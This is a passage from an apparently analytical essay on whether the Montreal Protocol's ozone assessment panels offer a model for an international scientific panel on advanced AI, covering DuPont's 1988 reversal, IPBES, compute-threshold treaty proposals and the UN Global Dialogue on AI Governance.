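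Developing countries can also turn to the Chinese organisation and the American initiative, which both offer cooperation on AI. A government that joins one of them may come to rely on its assessments too. If the UN creates the global fund for AI that its Secretary-General has proposed, it should keep the fund separate from the panel, so that no country suspects the experts of tailoring their findings to suit donors or recipients.

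The comparison with the Multilateral Fund has a more basic limit. Rich countries paid China and India to join the ozone treaty because those two could have undone it by using CFCs on a large scale. Few of the countries that now want help with AI could undo an agreement on advanced models. The United States and China could, because they develop most of these models, but they do not need aid. Benefits for poorer countries can widen an assessment's membership and make it fairer, but they give the United States and China very little reason to trust it.

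## Effect on policy and the limits of the comparison

Money and trade restrictions helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, so the panels' reports explain only part of the treaty's success. How large a part matters for AI, because some proposals use the ozone panels as a model. For example, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list SAP among the bodies that a commission on advanced AI could follow. The argument for copying the ozone panels has three premises:

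1. The assessments helped bring about the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals.
2. They had this effect because of how governments designed the panels.
3. AI resembles ozone in the respects that matter.

### What the Ozone Trends Panel found

In 1985, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and a second report suggested from satellite data that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide. In October 1986 NASA, two other American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the Ozone Trends Panel to check both claims. Its scientists went further than an ordinary assessment by reanalysing nearly all the satellite and ground-based measurements themselves.

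The satellite claim was wrong. The instruments used a plate to measure incoming sunlight, and researchers had misjudged how fast it degraded in orbit. After the panel corrected the data against ground stations, the fall in ozone between 1978 and 1985 was 2 to 3 per cent, not roughly 7. The normal weakening of the sun over those years could account for 0.7 to 2 percentage points of that fall.

But ground stations, which had a longer record, showed a real decline. Between 1969 and 1986, average ozone fell by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent over a northern band that covers most of the United States and Europe. In winter it fell by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, whereas models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. The panel wrote that CFCs and other gases might explain all or only part of this loss.

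### DuPont's change of mind

DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Three American senators asked it to stop in February 1988, and its chairman refused in early March. Three weeks later, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available.

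The Ozone Trends Panel had published its findings in between, on 15 March. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, was the panel's only member from industry. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how McFarland and a colleague, Joseph Steed, recommended ending nearly all CFC production as soon as the findings were public. Senior managers agreed in less than a week.

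This is good evidence that an assessment changed a decision. The price of CFCs and the state of the substitutes can hardly have changed in three weeks, while the published evidence had changed a great deal. DuPont also had an employee who had examined that evidence as part of the assessment and could tell managers it was sound.

Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had mostly decided in 1986 to support international controls on CFCs, and for commercial reasons. American companies had too much factory capacity after the ban on most CFC spray cans, and CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it would face less competition because few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, and only governments could take CFCs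 off the market everywhere.

The same history also gives the scientists some credit for the events of 1986. That June, Steed and McFarland ran models with assumptions similar to those in the recent international assessment and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. In September, DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

DuPont's plan was also riskier than it looks in hindsight. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*) that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away. DuPont had just found that a promising replacement for an electronics solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies later switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining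 CFC business. Commercial interest explains why DuPont could accept a phase-out, but the panel's findings best explain why it did so that March.

### From findings to tighter controls

The 1987 protocol required cuts of about half. It also gave the parties two ways to go further, which IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes as a clever feature of the treaty. The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls through an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

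The protocol's own panels finished their first reports in 1989, and UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) summarised them for the parties. The air then contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the Antarctic hole had begun to form at 1.5 to 2. The report projected that chlorine would at least double over the next century even if every country carried out the protocol. To return the Antarctic ozone layer to something like its natural state, governments would have to phase out CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, the last two of which the treaty did not yet cover. The technology panel judged that the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000.

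The economists found it very hard to put a monetary value on the benefits of protecting the ozone layer, but had no doubt that they were much greater than the costs. A delegate who read the synthesis therefore knew that the treaty was too weak, what controls would be strong enough, and that those controls were feasible.

Ten years later the panels published a history of their own work, UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), which sets their findings beside the parties' decisions. The two main steps were these:

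| Meeting | What the panels had reported | What the parties decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London, 1990 | Man-made chlorine and bromine cause the ozone hole; ozone is falling over the north in winter; industry can replace most CFCs | Phase-outs instead of a 50 per cent cut; controls on more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone is falling in both hemispheres, even in summer; methyl bromide is a significant cause; industry can almost stop using CFCs by 1995 to 1997 | Earlier phase-out dates; controls on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes |

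The match is close, but the panels' own members edited this history, and a finding that comes before a decision does not necessarily cause it. Some governments supported a complete phase-out before the 1989 reports existed. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for one in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and the twelve countries of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989. The Ozone Trends Panel probably influenced these governments more than the protocol's panels did.

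The evidence that assessments influenced policy is stronger for the period before the Copenhagen meeting. In October 1991 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization reported that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected. In response, DuPont brought its phase-out deadlines forward by three to five years, to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Its executives then used the latest research to urge the American government to move faster too.

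The assessments helped to tighten the treaty, but they had much less to do with governments signing it in 1987, before anyone had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the American negotiator, told the US Senate in testimony on climate policy that the most extraordinary thing about the protocol was that governments accepted real short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative (Benedick, 2005).

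### Four explanations of the protocol's success

Scholars who think expertise mattered disagree about which kind. Edward Parson emphasises the assessment of technology. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), Parson describes two American studies from around 1980, by the Rand Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences. They estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25 and 50 per cent respectively, whatever the price. Officials who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contradict the industry. The 1989 panel had that knowledge because many of its members were engineers who were already replacing CFCs.

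Peter Haas gives more credit to a network of people. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, describes an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem. They persuaded individuals and gained influence over the offices where governments made decisions. Most importantly, they won over the United States and DuPont, and this changed the choices open to everyone else. McFarland's role in March 1988 fits this account well.

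Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that scientific knowledge has such a direct effect. Litfin argues that people have to frame the knowledge first, and that much of the influence on policy came from the framing. Models of the mid-1980s predicted modest ozone losses decades ahead, which could sound like a reason to wait. American officials instead asked how much the world would have to cut CFC production to stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere, and the answer was an immediate cut of 85 per cent. Both results came from the same chemistry, but the second made a freeze look far too weak. The 1989 synthesis also used chlorine levels to show what each policy option would achieve.

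The fourth explanation is that controls became cheap enough. *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an article on the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, argues that progress on alternatives opened the way for policy long before 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe add that companies that used CFCs faced little cost, since CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Cheap substitutes can't have been enough, because governments and manufacturers first had to know that the substitutes would work, and an industry that doubted it had no reason to look for them. On the other hand, no panel could have made a 95 per cent cut feasible just by describing it. Parson's account has the best evidence for anyone designing an assessment, because it compares two ways of asking the same question. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect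 of how the question was asked, because by 1989 companies also had nine more years of technological development and a treaty that gave them a reason to use it.

### Was the panels' design the reason?

People who worked on the ozone treaty tend to think that scientific assessments influenced policy. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) credits expert advice that went straight to governments, "unedited and uncensored for political convenience".

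However, the Ozone Trends Panel, the assessment with the most visible effect, did not have this design. It started work before the Montreal Protocol existed, so no parties had asked it a question or appointed its members. NASA and its partners organised it for one purpose, and it had an effect because its data were new, its scientists were respected and a major company had taken part.

Governments approve the summaries of IPBES reports, but IPBES has had less effect on their actions than the ozone panels have. It has had considerable influence on the wording of their agreements. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, agreed in December 2022, includes the estimate of one million species and repeats the IPBES ranking of the main causes of decline: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation (such as fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.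 Its targets address each of these causes. The framework also uses the phrase "nature's contributions to people", followed by "including ecosystem functions and services", so it contains the terms preferred by both sides of that dispute.

Campaigners and a coalition of governments had for years promoted the best-known target, to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. IPBES supplied the reasons for acting, but the target did not come from IPBES, which is not allowed to recommend such a figure.

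The agreement has no binding schedule like the one for CFCs. Each country writes its own national plan. Revised plans were due by the end of the UN biodiversity summit in Cali in November 2024, but only 44 of 196 parties had submitted one by then. Governments missed all 20 of the previous global targets, which they adopted before IPBES existed.

An independent panel reviewed IPBES at the end of its first work programme. *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. It credits IPBES for its assessments but concludes that IPBES had done much less to help governments use them. IPBES keeps a public database of cases in which its work influenced a decision. The database is useful for finding examples, but it can't show how often the work had no influence.

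Pollination is one of the clearer examples. In December 2016, ten months after IPBES published its assessment, the Netherlands and a group of other countries formed a coalition to protect pollinators and promised to write national strategies. The European Union went much further in 2018, when it banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, but its officials relied on an evaluation by the EU's own food safety authority. They had already restricted the same insecticides in 2013, before the IPBES assessment. A regulator that has to defend a ban in court needs an assessment of particular products under its own rules, which IPBES does not provide.

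There is little research on the panels' effect on national policy. Ruckert, Shafaque and colleagues (2025), in *Science Policy Interfaces in Global Environmental Governance*, reviewed 60 publications, mainly about IPBES and the IPCC, to advise on a new panel for drug-resistant infections. They treat a panel as effective when its output is credible, relevant and legitimate. Those qualities may well be necessary, but a report can have all three without changing any law. More than two-thirds of countries, for example, have not started to carry out their national plans on drug resistance, and most of them seem unlikely to be held back by the lack of a better summary of the science.

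Comparing two cases can't show whether line-by-line approval explains the weaker effect of IPBES, because the ozone panels also had an easier problem and a stronger treaty. The UN's committee on atomic radiation helps a little as a third case, because its design differs from that of both IPBES and the ozone panels. Its members represent particular states and it has no treaty of its own, yet Velasco and colleagues point out that bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape safety standards. Like the ozone panels, the committee has a regular user with the authority to act, which IPBES mostly lacks.

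The second premise is therefore only partly true. There is reasonable evidence that asking working engineers what was feasible helped, but little evidence that the rest of the design would produce the same results elsewhere.

### Is AI enough like ozone?

*Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an attempt to do for greenhouse gases what the Montreal Protocol had done for ozone-depleting CFCs, but that greenhouse gas emissions lacked the features that had made the earlier treaty work. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, disagrees with people who dismiss ozone as an easy victory that holds no lessons for climate negotiators. Under either position, the problems still need to be compared feature by feature.

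| | Ozone | Biodiversity | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would have to change | A few large chemical companies and their customers | Hundreds of millions of farmers, fishers, loggers and builders | A handful of leading developers, plus anyone who can run an open model |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within a few years | Different for each place and activity | Better safeguards and narrower systems, with no full replacement |
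| Agreement on the harm | Strong from 1988 | Strong on the decline, weaker on what to value | Strong on some current harms, weak on catastrophic ones |
| Military value | Low | Low | High |
| Treaty that can act on findings | Yes, with binding schedules | Yes, but countries set their own plans | None that limits advanced AI |

AI development most resembles CFC production in having few major producers. In the mid-1970s DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. An assessment that convinced five or six leading AI developers could make a real difference.

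But those companies are in a different position from DuPont, which had many other products and expected to sell the substitutes to the same customers. OpenAI sells little except AI. A developer that stopped training more capable models would probably lose its customers to a rival. Stopping also has less effect when copies of a model exist. CFCs that a factory does not make never reach the air, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it.

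Maxwell and Briscoe found that governments could use differences between companies, because some expected to gain from regulation. The same could be true in AI. A developer with unusually good safeguards would benefit from a rule that made its rivals match them, and organisations that buy AI would benefit from safer products. These interests are weaker than DuPont's in 1986, when the company could expect a new market with prices several times higher.

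Ho, Bengio and colleagues set out the scientific differences three years before the UN AI Panel first met. They noted that experts disagreed about the main risks, that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, and that its capabilities were changing too fast to predict well. By comparison, the IPCC had 14,000 papers to draw on for a recent assessment. Ozone researchers worked out in the 1930s how the ozone layer maintains itself and began monitoring it worldwide in the 1950s, long before anyone asked them about CFCs.

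Ho and colleagues also worry about politics, because the study of advanced AI risk is too young to provide much of a buffer against it. Climate science is an established discipline, so an expert whom a government nominates still has to answer to other climate scientists. They suggest that a new body should hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as IPBES did. They conclude that a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances but might fail to build a consensus, especially if it aimed at broad political representation. They also conclude that smaller, less formal advisory panels might cope better with the speed of change.

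The UN AI Panel agreed on a report within four months, so its broad membership did not keep it from working quickly. It is harder to say whether that breadth prevented a real consensus, because the panel does not publish its members' disagreements.

Military value is probably the most serious difference between AI and ozone-depleting chemicals. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but having more of them could not give a country a decisive advantage. With AI, a government may accept every finding about the risk and still refuse to slow development because it fears that a rival won't. Better evidence made agreement on ozone easier in 1987, but evidence that an AI model is dangerously powerful may also increase military demand for it.

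### What a treaty would have to count

The chemicals in the Montreal Protocol have names and formulas, and factories can report how many tonnes they make. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for an AI treaty and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. They disagree widely about the amount:

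| Proposal | Threshold (computing operations in training) |
| --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap reflects different aims, since a few of the proposals also set a higher limit above which only an international laboratory could build models. But there is also little agreement on where the danger starts. CFC-11 didn't raise this problem because each tonne did about the same amount of damage.

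Any threshold would also go out of date as developers learned to get better performance from the same amount of computation. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to revise it, much as the ozone parties adjust their schedules. An assessment panel would have an obvious role in such a treaty. For now, many international efforts on AI rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights and democracy and sets no limit on what developers may build.

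### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN AI Panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, the only forum tied to the panel. At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait and said of the evidence, "what we do with it is now up to all of us", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Governments then had two days in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026, to discuss the findings along with many other subjects.

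The resolution that created the Dialogue lets governments and other groups exchange views and experience but gives them no power to adopt rules. The co-chairs summarise the discussion. After the New York session in 2027, they are also to look for common ground on priorities, and their findings will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised the panel.

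Suppose the panel found that developers could keep reliable records of everything their agents do, at little cost, but that few do. If the finding were about refrigerants, the parties to the Montreal Protocol could question the experts in July, negotiate a requirement in November and bind each other to it the following year. In the Dialogue, ministers could welcome the finding and the co-chairs could mention it in their summary, but any requirement would have to come from elsewhere.

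National regulators, testing institutes, standards bodies and large buyers can all act without a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, already sets duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold. These bodies may be more useful readers for the panel than the Dialogue, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for the radiation committee. But regulators prefer assessments that fit their own legal tests. The EU used its own evaluation of neonicotinoids, and it may do the same with AI because the AI Act has its own scientific panel.

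### Which lessons depend on a treaty?

Several of the most useful practices from ozone do not need a treaty. The technology panel told governments what industry could do, by when, and which problems would remain. An AI panel could do the same for safeguards by reporting which of them work, what they cost and which companies already use them. Developers will often say that a measure is impractical, and officials today are about as poorly equipped to contradict them as American officials were in 1980.

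An AI panel could also copy the calculation that made the 1989 synthesis so persuasive, which showed what would happen if everybody complied with the existing rules. The panel would assess which serious risks would remain if every leading developer kept all of its published safety commitments. The answer would be partly a matter of judgement, because AI has no equivalent of chlorine to measure. It would still give governments more information than separate lists of risks and commitments, without recommending any policy.

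The Ozone Trends Panel's treatment of the satellite data is worth copying too. The panel rejected an alarming claim and confirmed a smaller one in the same report, which made it harder to accuse its scientists of exaggerating. An AI panel will have many chances to do the same, because many striking AI results come from a single test.

Other practices would achieve little without a treaty. Governments can send a panel questions and a deadline, but the deadline has much less force if no decision follows it. TEAP's recommendations on exemptions and its estimates for the Multilateral Fund have no equivalent in AI, because there is no comparable ban or fund. The four-year review works because the parties have promised to reconsider their controls at the end of it.

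The panel's freedom from government editing may depend on the lack of a treaty. If a future treaty tied a limit on AI training to the panel's findings, the reports could seriously harm governments' interests, and the United States and China would want much more say over who wrote them.
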